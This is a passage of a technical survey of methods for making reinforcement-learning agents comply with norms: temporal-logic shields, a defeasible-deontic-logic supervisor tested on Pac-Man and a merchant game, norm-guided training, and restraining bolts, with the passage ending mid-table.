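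The number of combinations doubles with every additional fact. Twenty facts give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations and thirty give more than a billion. If the prover took a millisecond for each, twenty facts would take about 17 minutes and thirty about 12 days. Engineers can leave out facts that don't appear in the norms. They run the algorithm once, before training, and don't have to repeat it unless the norms change, in which case they also have to rebuild the shield.

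### Norms about actions

Many norms concern what an agent does, but the labels in this setting describe only states. A car at a red light has a duty to stop. Because "stop" is an action, not a label, the algorithm counts the duty as unmet and lists every red light as a bad state, even though the car can comply by stopping. It also misses the ban on drinking at the wheel, because it does not list a state in which someone is driving as bad.

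A second algorithm describes each action by the facts before and after it. Stopping becomes "driving now, and not driving in the next state". The algorithm then tests every combination of facts with every action. If an action makes a bad state compliant, the action becomes mandatory there. If it causes a violation in a state that was otherwise fine, the specification prohibits it. For the red light, Neufeld gives

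G(red light → (driving ∧ X ¬driving))

This formula gives the wrong result if the light stays red for two steps. By the second step the car has stopped, so "driving" is false and the stationary car violates the formula.

Other actions are hard to describe by their effects. Neufeld's example is a duty to sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into your lane. If we describe sounding the horn as "the other car is swerving now but not in the next state", a driver who sounds it in vain violates the formula, while a driver who does nothing complies if the other car happens to correct its course. The method is reliable only if no two actions share a description and each description covers all the outcomes the action can have.

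This difficulty comes from labelling only states, not from LTL itself. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields read the agent's actions as well as the facts, so a specification for them could mention "horn" directly. Neufeld notes that adding action labels would mean revising any learning method that uses the specification.

### Why contrary-to-duty obligations remain a problem

Contrary-to-duty obligations are hard to specify in temporal logic even when every action has a label. A compliance specification divides runs into those that satisfy it and those that don't, and there are two ways to divide them.

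In Forrester's example, a fully compliant run contains no murders, so the duty to murder gently never comes into force. Neufeld and colleagues prove that we can delete such a duty without changing the specification.

Under weak compliance, a violation is acceptable as long as the agent meets the duty that the violation triggers. If the ban on murder doesn't interact with other norms, it then has no effect, and an agent can murder any number of times and still comply, as long as it does so gently.

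Weak compliance suits the Privacy Act, where destroying the data makes up for collecting it, but not cases where the second duty only makes a violation less bad. In those cases, the agent should avoid the violation when it can and meet the second duty when it can't, but neither specification expresses that preference.

### The Merchant experiment

Neufeld and colleagues designed a small computer game to show what their specifications can and can't do. A merchant travels through a forest to a market, cutting wood from trees and ore from rocks along the way. It can move in four directions, extract resources, pick them up, unload its goods or fight. It earns rewards for extracting resources, picking them up and delivering them. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can end an attack by fighting or by handing over its goods. The merchant may not immediately return to the cell it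 just left.

The agent needed about 8,000 training episodes to find the best route. Nothing in the game was random, so the researchers then examined only one game for each set of norms. They compared the LTL specifications with a normative supervisor, which uses a deontic prover at each step to remove non-compliant actions.

The first norm base required the merchant to be environmentally friendly. Deforestation counted as unfriendly, and picking up wood counted as deforestation, but the merchant could pick up wood if it was carrying none. A stricter version also counted cutting wood from a tree as deforestation but permitted it whenever picking up wood was permitted, so one permission depended on another, as in the Privacy Act. The second norm base required the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas, and to negotiate by handing over its goods if it was in one.

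| Norm base | Best route under the LTL specification | Route with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental, first version | Takes one piece of wood, but still cuts other trees | Same behaviour |
| Environmental, stricter version | Cuts and takes wood from only one tree | Same behaviour |
| Pacifist, full compliance | Cannot leave the area around its home | Crosses the first dangerous area, hands over its goods, then avoids the second |
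| Pacifist, weak compliance | Crosses both dangerous areas | As above |

In the first version, the merchant kept cutting trees because cutting alone earned a small reward. The algorithm handled the linked permissions in the stricter version, but its description of cutting, "tree here now, wood here in the next state", was too broad. It also describes walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is already lying. On a map with such a cell, a merchant carrying wood could not make that move.

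Both failures that the proofs predict occurred under the pacifist norms. The merchant had to cross one dangerous area to get anywhere, so full compliance kept it at home. Weak compliance let it enter a second dangerous area that it could have avoided. Only the supervisor produced the intended behaviour.

The comparison was uneven. The researchers ran the supervisor with a trained agent but built no shields, because the shielding tool they had in mind was still under development. Instead, they hand-picked the best routes that satisfied each LTL specification. The experiment therefore shows which behaviour the formulas allow on one map made for the purpose, but it does not measure how well a shield would perform.

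### Using shields as ethical filters

A shield can enforce norms that reduce to a list of situations to avoid, even if the norm base contains exceptions, priorities and constitutive norms. It can also look ahead to keep an agent away from places where every action breaks a norm, whereas the supervisor in this experiment considered only immediate violations.

But the shield no longer contains the reasons behind the norms. The merchant's specification mentions wood but not deforestation or the environment. Unless engineers had kept the norm base and the prover's reasoning, an auditor could see what the shield blocked but not why. Neufeld counts this as a loss of transparency.

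Shields also work poorly when some violation is unavoidable. A classical shield then has no action to allow, and a probabilistic shield treats all violations alike. In a dangerous area, the merchant breaks two norms by fighting the bandits and only one by handing over the goods, but both actions violate "never be in danger" equally.

Neufeld and colleagues suggested training an agent on several objectives, so that it aims for full compliance and falls back on weak compliance when full compliance is unlikely. They also pointed to linear dynamic logic over finite traces, an extension of LTL that can express weak compliance more naturally.

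In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) used answer set programming instead of temporal logic. In answer set programming, a solver searches for consistent sets of conclusions from a list of rules. They wrote norms as "weak constraints", which the solver may break for a penalty. The solver can therefore rank imperfect outcomes, comparing violations of the more important norms first, instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

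One of their test cases has three norms for a holiday cottage: there must be no fence; if there is one, it must be white; and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation and the third is an exception. For a fenced cottage by the sea, the solver correctly did not derive a duty to have a white fence.

Hatschka and colleagues also used their method to filter Pac-Man's actions. They report game performance comparable to earlier work using defeasible deontic logic, with ethically preferable results. They call the filter a "shield", but it relies on a solver that weighs norms against each other, not on a safety game. The designer must set the weights and priority levels and identify which actions are incompatible.

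## How does a normative supervisor find the permitted actions?

A normative supervisor keeps the norms themselves, with their exceptions and priorities, and reasons about them at every step, whereas a shield uses a formula that engineers compute before the agent runs. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced this design in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) and tested it more fully a year later. Their supervisor attaches to a trained agent.

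### Facts, rules and priorities

The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, which combines the norm base and a description of the present situation into a defeasible theory with four parts:

D = ⟨F, R_O, R_C, >⟩

F is the set of facts, simple statements that are currently true. R_O contains the regulative rules, which create obligations, prohibitions and permissions. R_C contains the constitutive rules. The superiority relation, >, determines which rule prevails when two rules conflict.

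Rules also differ in strength:

| Type of rule | Written | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | a → b | If a holds, b always follows |
| Defeasible | a ⇒ b | If a holds, b follows unless a conflicting rule prevents it |
| Defeater | a ⇝ b | If a holds, this blocks the default conclusion ¬b, but b does not follow either |

A letter after the arrow shows whether the conclusion is a fact (C) or an obligation (O). For example, "ward ⇒O ¬photo" means that people in a hospital ward normally ought not to take photographs. A defeater with the letter O expresses an explicit permission, because it stops a prohibition without creating a duty.

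### When an obligation follows

The notation +∂O p means that p is obligatory by default, given the theory. To establish this, a theorem prover needs a rule in favour of p and an answer to every rule against it. A rule is "applicable" if all its conditions hold and "discarded" if one of them fails. Write R[p] for the regulative rules that conclude p, and Rsd[p] for those among them that are strict or defeasible. Then +∂O p requires two things:

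1. ∃ r ∈ Rsd[p] such that r is applicable. In words, some applicable rule, other than a defeater, makes p obligatory.
2. ∀ s ∈ R[¬p], either s is discarded, or ∃ t ∈ R[p] such that t is applicable and t > s. In words, every rule against p either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule for p.

If s is a defeater, t must be a strict or defeasible rule. Two defeaters never conflict, because permission to do something is compatible with permission not to do it. The rule t that counters an objection need not be r.

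Neufeld and colleagues illustrate the logic with three abstract rules. With a hospital's photography rules filled in, they become:

- r0: ward ⇒O ¬photo (no photographs in wards)
- r1: press ⇝O photo (the press officer may take them)
- r2: police ⇒O photo (staff must take them if the police request it), with r2 > r0

| Facts | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ward | photographs forbidden | r0 applies and nothing opposes it |
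| ward, press | photographs permitted but not required | r1 blocks r0 but creates no duty |
| ward, police | photographs obligatory | r2 outranks r0 |
| none of these | no duty either way | no rule applies, so photographs are weakly permitted |

If the engineers forgot to rank r2 above r0, the two rules would block each other in the third row, and neither duty would follow. If r0 were strict, the press officer's permission would have no effect.

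The supervisor uses SPINdle, a prover by Lam and Governatori. The time needed to derive all the conclusions grows linearly with the size of the theory, which makes the logic practical for a check at every step.

### One decision, step by step

In the Pac-Man agent, the supervisor sits between the component that reports the state of the game and the policy that picks a move. One translator turns the game state into facts, another turns the norm base into rules, and SPINdle reasons about these facts and rules.

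Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells north, at column 2, row 5. The norm base, called "vegan", contains only the norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

1. The first translator writes down the facts: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) and scared. It leaves out the food pellets because no norm mentions them.
2. The second translator generates the constitutive norms that matter for these positions. A ghost is "in north range" if it is at most one step from the cell that Pac-Man would enter by going north. That cell is (2,4), so the translator adds: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) →C inNorthRange.
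3. It adds the ban on eating ghosts, ⇒O ¬eat. Nothing stands before the arrow, so the ban always applies.
4. It adds a rule that connects eating with moving: scared, inNorthRange, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬North.
5. SPINdle derives that the ghost is in north range, then that Pac-Man ought not to eat it, and finally that Pac-Man ought not to go north. It finds no such prohibition for the other four actions.
6. The supervisor removes "north" and passes on "south", "east", "west" and "stop", if the walls allow them.
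7. The policy picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value. If north has a Q-value of 310, east 180 and the others less, Pac-Man goes east.

If the ghost were one cell closer, the supervisor would also remove "stop", because the ghost could walk into Pac-Man.

Neufeld writes the resulting policy as

π_N(s) = the action a in A_N(s) with the highest Q(s, a)

where A_N(s) contains the actions in state s that the prover does not show to be forbidden. If it shows that all of them are, a separate procedure chooses the least bad ones.

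The supervisor regenerates the constitutive norms at each step because SPINdle slows down as the number of rules grows, and a full set would need a separate rule for every pair of nearby positions in the maze.

### Why the eating rule runs backwards

The rule in step 4 is needed because SPINdle applies rules only from left to right. With the more natural rule that going north counts as eating the ghost, or North →C eat, SPINdle could derive that Pac-Man eats the ghost from the fact that he goes north. It could not derive a ban on going north from the ban on eating, so the translator has to write that inference as a separate rule.

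This solution works for prohibitions but fails for some obligations. Suppose an agent must leave a burning room that has a left door and a right door. A rule that turns the duty to leave into a duty to use the left door would be wrong, since the right door is just as good. Adding a matching rule for the right door would create two contradictory duties, since the agent can take only one action at a time.

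Neufeld's dissertation solves this with a second way of reasoning. For each available action, the supervisor temporarily adds the fact that the agent performs it and runs the prover again. It rejects the action if some p is then obligatory but the prover cannot derive that p is true. For either door, the prover derives that the agent leaves, so the duty is met. The supervisor rejects staying put because the duty is then unmet.

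This method allows constitutive norms in their natural form and handles a wider range of norm bases. However, it runs the prover once per action, whereas the original method usually runs it once per step. Neufeld used it for the merchant, who had a duty to negotiate with bandits, and kept the faster original method for Pac-Man.

### The Pac-Man tests

The maze measures 20 × 11 cells and holds 97 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which move at random. If a ghost that is not scared catches Pac-Man, he loses 500 points and the game ends. He can eat both ghosts after each power pellet, for 200 points each. The maximum score is 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

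Neufeld and colleagues trained two agents for 250 games each. The reward-seeking agent learned to hunt scared ghosts. The training of the other, ghost-avoiding agent did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it learned to keep away from both. Each agent then played 1,000 games under each condition:

| Agent | Norm base | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
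|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | none | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Reward-seeking | vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Reward-seeking | vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Ghost-avoiding | none | 90.5% | 1,208.11 | 0.007 / 0.06 |
| Ghost-avoiding | vegan | 91.4% | 1,216.67 | 0.005 / 0.015 |

Under the vegan norm base, the reward-seeking agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games instead of about 1,740, and it won almost as often as before. Its average score fell by 398 points. The uneaten ghosts account for about 340 of those points, and other effects, such as detours, account for only around 58.

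The "vegetarian" norm base forbids eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. The agent ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games, still ate most of the orange ghosts it had eaten before, and regained about a third of the lost score.

Without any supervisor, the ghost-avoiding agent ate only 0.067 ghosts per game and scored about as much as the supervised reward-seeking agent. A designer who only wanted Pac-Man to leave ghosts alone could therefore have come close to the vegan result with a simple change to the training. The vegetarian result is better evidence for the supervisor, because neither trained agent distinguished between the ghosts as the norm required.

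The number of violations also varied with the amount of training and the length of the test. In the first version of the experiment, Neufeld and colleagues ran only 100 games, and the reward-seeking agent ate no ghosts under the vegan norm base and one blue ghost in the vegetarian test. With more training and 1,000 games, the pattern reversed. When violations are this rare, 100 games are too few to estimate reliably how often they will happen.

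In the vegan games, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach a conclusion, and 97 milliseconds at most, on an ordinary laptop. The theories rarely contained more than 50 rules. In the rare cases where every action broke the norm, comparing the actions took another 46 milliseconds on average. This is fast enough for a game, but the agent has to wait for SPINdle before every move. Neufeld and colleagues expect the delay to matter more with larger norm bases and in applications that need very fast reactions.

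### Comparison with a trained-in constraint

The vegan version of Pac-Man comes from *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018). That experiment took a different approach, using examples to teach an agent not to eat ghosts.

The researchers first needed examples of good behaviour, which human players could have supplied. They instead trained an agent with a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten and recorded 100 of its games, replacing 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error. They then applied inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what rewards would explain the observed behaviour. The inferred reward for eating a ghost was large and negative. Finally, they trained a new agent on the inferred rewards.

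Over 100 games, this agent averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. Over 1,000 games, the supervised agent averaged 1,209.86 points and 0.043 ghosts. These results don't show which method works better. The difference between 3 ghosts in 100 games and 43 in 1,000 is too small to mean much. The difference in score may be due to different training, since Noothigattu and colleagues' unrestricted agent also scored 68 points more than its counterpart.

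The methods differ more clearly when someone wants to change the norm. The inferred rewards depend on four features: pellets eaten, ghosts eaten, winning and losing. None of these distinguishes ghosts by colour, so to get a vegetarian Pac-Man, the researchers would have to add a feature, collect new demonstrations and train again.

Noothigattu and colleagues also built a component that switches between the constrained agent and one that only maximises the score. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the constraint counts. With λ at 0.215 or below, the combined agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. A designer has to find such a threshold by experiment, but can write a prohibition directly into a norm base.

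At moderate values of λ, the component learned to use the constrained agent whenever a ghost was scared and the score-maximising agent at other times. An observer can see which agent is in control at each moment. Neufeld and colleagues object that this gives no justification for the choice, and doubt that the approach would stay transparent with more complex norms.

### Changing the norms without retraining

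The vegan norm base contains a separate ban on eating each ghost. Neufeld and colleagues made Pac-Man vegetarian by deleting the ban for the orange ghost, without changing the trained agent. Neufeld obtained the same behaviour by keeping the ban and adding an explicit permission to eat orange ghosts. This supports the claim that norms can change without retraining.

Such edits are easy only if the new norm uses concepts the supervisor already has. To ban eating ghosts, the researchers had to define "in range" for all five actions, using their knowledge of the game. A norm about leaving food for others, for example, would need its own definitions and additional facts from the game.

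An agent that doesn't retrain also can't plan around the new norms. It keeps pursuing outcomes that the supervisor will block, then takes its second choice. This hardly affected the number of wins in the large maze. Neufeld also tested a miniature maze with one ghost and few safe places, where the supervisor prevented all ghost-eating but the share of games won fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and the average score from 442 to 25. Stricter norm bases had a similar effect in the large maze, which is one reason to consider including norms in training as well.

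### Tracing a verdict

SPINdle reaches each conclusion by a chain of rules that people can inspect. Neufeld showed the value of this with a more abstract norm base that requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. Pac-Man behaves the same way as under the vegan norm base, but an auditor can now trace the ban on going north back to benevolence. The merchant's shield formulas had lost this kind of link.

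The derivation covers only the supervisor's part of the decision. It explains why Pac-Man did not go north, but not why the agent rated north highest or why it then preferred east to west. The rules can also become hard to read. With the faster reasoning method, each constitutive norm about an action needs up to three rules, and Neufeld warns that adding more rules makes it harder to see what the norm base does.

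### Recording violations

When no available action complies with the norms, the supervisor saves a report with the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, the available actions and the supervisor's output. Engineers can later feed the same state back into the supervisor to reproduce its reasoning.

Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to find out why the vegan agent still ate some ghosts. In all but one case across 2,000 games, Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost approaching from each side. In the other, it was in a dead end with a ghost at the entrance. The violations therefore came from situations with no compliant move, not from mistakes in the prover's reasoning. The researchers could then add norms to keep Pac-Man out of places where it might get trapped.

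The supervisor reports only the violations it can derive from its facts, so it can miss some. In an early test, Pac-Man ate a ghost and the supervisor did not report it.

### What Pac-Man cannot show

In Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man tests, the supervisor receives the exact position of every figure and always has correct information about whether a ghost is scared. In most real settings, an agent has to estimate such facts from cameras or other sensors and can get them wrong.

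Pac-Man also has only five actions, and its designers can define "eating a ghost" completely by positions on a grid. Few legal or moral concepts are so easy to define. In the 2021 paper, Neufeld and colleagues concede that the game offers few opportunities to work with meaningful ethical norms. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses Noothigattu and colleagues' version and notes that Pac-Man's behaviour is presumably meant to be ethical only to the extent that it does not eat ghosts. The experiments measure how well an agent follows a rule the researchers chose, so they provide no evidence about whether a norm base captures what is right.

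The merchant game added more norms and more exceptions, but its supervisor also received perfect information.

### A robot arm that relies on a camera

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) tested defeasible deontic logic in a setting where the facts can be wrong. Governatori, who co-wrote the Pac-Man papers, also took part. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a 3 × 3 grid from one cell to the opposite one, and the centre cell is off limits.

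The robot sees the scene through a camera and does not receive the cube's position. A world model, a neural network trained to predict what happens next, estimates the result of each possible push. Small models called probes read the cube's predicted position and the colour of a sign from the network's internal data. The prover then checks whether the predicted result is legal. A planner searches through sequences of up to three pushes, discards the illegal ones, carries out the first push of the sequence it selects, and then plans again.

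The rules include an exception that applies only after the robot meets an obligation. When a sign is yellow, the robot must push the cube to a checkpoint. If the cube has not been in the centre before, the sign then turns green, and a higher-ranked rule permits the robot to use the centre. When the robot could move the cube into the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time if the rules forbade it and 53.5% of the time if they permitted it.

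Over 400 runs, the robot kept the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of cases, 5.9 times as often as a version without legal constraints. It reached its goal in only 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the unconstrained version, partly because a violation could turn the sign red and stop the robot from moving on.

Waldner and colleagues then gave the same planner and rules exact positions from the simulator, and compliance rose to 93%. Errors in predicting and reading the cube's position had therefore caused most of the earlier violations.

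The experiment also supports two of the advantages claimed for the Pac-Man supervisor. While the robot was running, the researchers added a duty to return to the starting cell, and the robot complied in 82% of runs without retraining. They also logged every verdict with the rule and the facts behind it. By comparing the log with the cube's true positions, they could tell whether a failure came from perception or reasoning.

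Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push, so the logic added very little delay. However, the world had only nine cells and one cube, which could not rotate, and the researchers wrote the laws for the experiment. They expect further errors when the method moves from simulation to a physical robot.

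## Should the norms also shape what the agent learns?

An agent trained without the norms keeps heading for places where the Pac-Man supervisor will remove its best action. Several methods include the norms in training so that the agent can learn to account for them when it plans.

### What a step-by-step filter cannot foresee

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose route crosses private land. The supervisor intervenes only when the car reaches the boundary, so the car has to turn back and find another way. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds a one-way street leading up to the private road. The car must then either trespass or reverse illegally, although every earlier step was legal.

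Designers can try to keep an agent out of such traps by adding norms about where it may go. Neufeld and colleagues did this after the early test in which vegetarian Pac-Man ate a blue ghost and the supervisor did not report it. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The game made the ghost scared when Pac-Man arrived and then settled the collision, so the move was legal when Pac-Man chose it. They added a norm against entering such cells while a ghost was near. Over 1,000 games, vegetarian Pac-Man won 90.1% with the norm and 89.3% without it, and ate no blue ghosts either way.

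They then tried stricter norms that keep Pac-Man from eating power pellets, so that the ghosts never become scared. The "cautious" norm base is the vegan one plus a ban on entering the cells that hold power pellets. The "over-cautious" one bans entering regions of 3 × 4 cells around the pellets.

| Norm base | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 43 |
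| Vegan, cautious | 13.9% | 28.36 | 0 |
| Vegan, over-cautious | 0% | −174.95 | 0 |

Over-cautious Pac-Man cannot win, because the banned regions contain food pellets that he needs. Cautious Pac-Man could in principle win every game, since he can clear the maze without eating a power pellet. Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons why he rarely does. The banned cells act as walls, creating four more places where a ghost can corner him. The policy also still rates the banned move highest. When the supervisor removes that move, the next best is sometimes to stop, so he stands still until the situation changes or a ghost catches him.

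Both tests used the reward-seeking agent, so the new norms blocked a central part of what it had learned. An agent that sought power pellets less might have lost fewer games. But designers who add a norm to a finished policy can't count on the policy having a good alternative to the actions the norm forbids.

### Turning the prover's verdicts into penalties

In norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, the theorem prover judges the agent's actions during training without blocking them. The agent receives its usual reward for the task and a separate reward for the norms:

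R_N(s, a) = −1 if the prover shows that action a is forbidden in state s, and 0 otherwise

The agent learns two Q-values for each action. Q_x is the expected reward from the task. Q_N is the negative of the expected number of violations, with later violations counting for less. A legal move that leads into a trap therefore gets a low Q_N, whereas the supervisor does not look ahead to detect the trap.

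The agent can combine the two values by strict ranking or by a weighted sum. Under strict ranking, it keeps the actions with the highest Q_N and picks the one among them with the highest Q_x. Under a weighted sum, it picks the action with the highest Q_x + w · Q_N, for some positive weight w. Suppose the road through private land has a Q_x of 100 and a Q_N of −0.9, and a detour has a Q_x of 80 and a Q_N of 0. Strict ranking picks the detour. The weighted sum picks it only if w is greater than about 22.

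Neufeld calls a policy "ethical" if no other policy has a better expected total of norm rewards from any state. If such a policy exists, strict ranking yields one that also does as well as possible on the task, and so does a weighted sum with some weight w. The size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical, because multiplying every penalty by ten multiplies every Q_N by ten and leaves their order unchanged. In a weighted sum, however, w determines how heavily violations count against the task, as the penalty's size otherwise would, so somebody still has to find a suitable value.

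These proofs apply to exact Q-values, but a trained agent has only estimates. Neufeld tested the method in the miniature maze, which has 15 cells and 11 food pellets, and in the large maze. The agents trained for 9,000 games in the miniature maze and 300 in the large one, then played 1,000 games under each condition.

| Maze | Norms in training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
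|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | no | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 851 |
| Small | no | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Small | yes | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 142 |
| Small | yes | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 1 |
| Large | no | no | 90.8% | 1,545.91 | 1,669 |
| Large | no | yes | 91.1% | 1,216.41 | 43 |
| Large | yes | no | 91.9% | 1,228.40 | 34 |
| Large | yes | yes | 90.4% | 1,204.47 | 21 |

In the small maze, training with the norms removed most of the loss in performance from obeying them. The agent won more games than the unrestricted one and scored about as much. But without a supervisor it still ate 142 ghosts. With a supervisor, which only removed forbidden moves, it ate one, so nearly all of these violations must have been avoidable. The remaining ghost was another collision at a power pellet.

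In the large maze, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts with the supervisor alone and 34 with training alone, a difference too small to show which works better. With both, he ate 21. Neufeld suggests that training teaches Pac-Man to avoid some of the places where two scared ghosts can trap him.

In the small maze, both ways of combining the Q-values produced the same behaviour. The large maze had too many states to store a Q-value for each, so the agent estimated Q-values from features such as the number of ghosts nearby. Strict ranking failed completely there, because Pac-Man stayed in his starting position, where he had no chance of breaking a norm. An agent that puts any reduction in expected violations ahead of its whole task may do nothing. The results for the large maze therefore come from the weighted sum.

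### Counting violations

The penalty of −1 is the same whether an action breaks one norm or five. This matters when every option breaks some norm. In a dangerous area, the merchant breaks one norm by handing over its goods and two by fighting the bandits. Both actions receive a penalty of −1, so the merchant trained with norm-guided learning fought, which was more profitable.

Neufeld added a count of the norms that each action breaks immediately. The agent now chooses in three steps:

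1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_N.
2. Among those, keep the actions that break the fewest norms now.
3. Among those, take the action with the highest Q_x.

Suppose fighting and unloading both have a Q_N of −1, and their Q_x values are 60 and 20. The merchant fights without the second step and unloads with it. In the experiment, the merchant unloaded its goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and stayed out of the second. The supervisor had produced the same behaviour, but here no prover ran during play.

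On another map, a merchant who avoided the second dangerous area would have to cross two more later. The trained merchant deliberately entered the second area and so broke the norm fewer times overall. A filter that always prefers the most compliant action at the present step can't accept one violation now to avoid more later.

Neufeld proves that this policy minimises the expected number of non-compliant steps, with later steps discounted. Two features of this measure could produce odd choices. It counts a step that breaks five norms the same as a step that breaks one, because the number of norms broken serves only as a tie-breaker. Discounting also makes distant violations count for less. If γ is 0.9, two violations seven steps away count slightly less than one violation now, so the agent would accept them to stay compliant now.

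The tie-breaker also depends on exact ties. The merchant game has no randomness, so two actions can end up with the same Q_N. In a noisier environment, the estimates would rarely be equal, so the agent would seldom reach the second step.

Neufeld also avoided running a theorem prover at every step of training. An algorithm pairs every combination of the facts that the norms mention with every action, and stores the number of violations for each pair in a table called a normative filter. Building the table for the merchant took 484 milliseconds. Training for 3,000 episodes then took 21 milliseconds, compared with 4.5 seconds when the prover ran at every step. The same table can replace the prover in a runtime supervisor. Its size doubles with each additional fact, as with the algorithm that turns a norm base into LTL.

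### Restraining bolts

The prover evaluates one moment at a time, so none of these methods can handle a duty to do something before a deadline. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) developed a way to train agents on rules about whole sequences in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*. They named it after the device in *Star Wars* that restricts what a droid can do.

A restraining bolt is a set of pairs (φ, r). Each φ is a formula in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite sequences, and r is the reward for satisfying it. The bolt and the agent can use different information. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can find the food and the guests, but it can't recognise individual guests or remember what each one has received. The bolt requires it to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors.

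An algorithm translates each formula into an automaton, much as in the construction of a shield. After each action, the bolt uses its own sensors to update the automata. It then passes their current states to the agent, together with any extra reward:

total reward = R(s, a, s′) + the sum of rᵢ over all formulas φᵢ whose automaton is in an accepting state

The robot learns a policy that depends on its own state and on the states of the automata, which record its progress on each rule. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning on these combined states can find the best policy for the total reward, even though the agent never receives the bolt's data.

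However, if r is small compared with the agent's other rewards, the policy with the highest total reward may break the bolt's rule. De Giacomo and colleagues note that choosing the scale of the rewards is important but don't cover it in their paper.

The researchers tested the method on the arcade game Breakout, in which a player steers a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. The bolt required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. Under the same bolt, an agent that could only move the paddle learned to do this in a one-hour experiment, and one that could also shoot at the bricks learned it in a five-minute experiment. The researchers chose these time limits so that the agent would always find a policy that obeyed the bolt. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn such rules, but give little evidence of how reliably an agent would learn them in a fixed time.

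### Why rewarding compliance can backfire

Restraining bolts reward an agent for satisfying a rule, which causes trouble when the rule is conditional. An agent satisfies "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" whenever it is somewhere else, so it can collect rewards for compliance by doing nothing.

In 2024, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, worked out an example. A merchant stands in a dangerous area, with a rock, a tree and the market ahead. It earns 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item it delivers. The bolt pays r points for every step that does not break the ban on cutting wood, and γ is 0.9. The merchant has three plans to choose from:

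- **Comply:** take only the ore and deliver it, which takes ten steps.
- **Cut wood:** take and deliver both, losing r once.
- **Stall:** stay in the dangerous area for fifteen steps, making hopeless attempts to escape, then lose 50 points when the damage reaches its limit.

Complying beats cutting wood only if the reward r is more than 103.14, enough to outweigh the 50 points for the wood and the discounted 100 points for delivering it. Complying beats stalling only if r is less than 59.99, because stalling earns r for five extra steps. No value of r meets both conditions. In the researchers' experiments, agents did get stuck in cycles that prolonged the game.

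The normative restraining bolt solves this by describing violations and penalising them, so a merchant who stalls earns nothing for obeying the ban. In the example, stalling is worth about −10 points and complying about 75, so any penalty above 103.14 produces the right behaviour.

The formulas can also express duties with deadlines. Here F is the temporal operator "at some point" and U is "until":

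| Norm | Formula for a violation |
|---|---|
| Whenever q is true, p must be true | F(q ∧ ¬p) |
| Once q is true, p must stay true until deadline d | F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) |
| Once q is true, p must become true before deadline d | F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) |

After a violation, the automaton returns to an earlier state, so the agent receives another penalty if it repeats the violation. To represent an exception, designers add a reward that offsets the penalty when the exception applies. They must still find suitable penalties by trial and error, which is difficult when norms conflict. There is also no proof that the best policy minimises violations.

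### Ranking the norms

In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replaced trial and error with a calculation. (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning.) In their "ordered normative restraining bolt", each norm is a separate objective with its own Q-value, and designers state only which norms matter more. The ranking defines which policies are acceptable:

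Π₁ = all policies
Πᵢ₊₁ = the policies in Πᵢ with the fewest expected violations of norm i, from every state

As usual, later violations count for less. The agent should follow a policy that remains after every round of elimination. With two norms, for example, the agent never accepts more violations of the higher-ranked norm to reduce violations of the lower-ranked one.

The agent itself uses a weighted sum. It takes the action with the highest value of

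Q_x(s, a) + r₁Q₁(s, a) + … + rₙQₙ(s, a)

where Qᵢ is minus the expected number of violations of norm i and rᵢ is its weight. Before training, an algorithm works out which policies could be best under some set of weights and picks one that fits the ranking. It then computes the smallest weights that make this policy beat the others. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy that fits the ranking always exists, and that any policy that is optimal under the computed weights fits it.

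They tested the method in three versions of the merchant game.

| Norms | Computed weights | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
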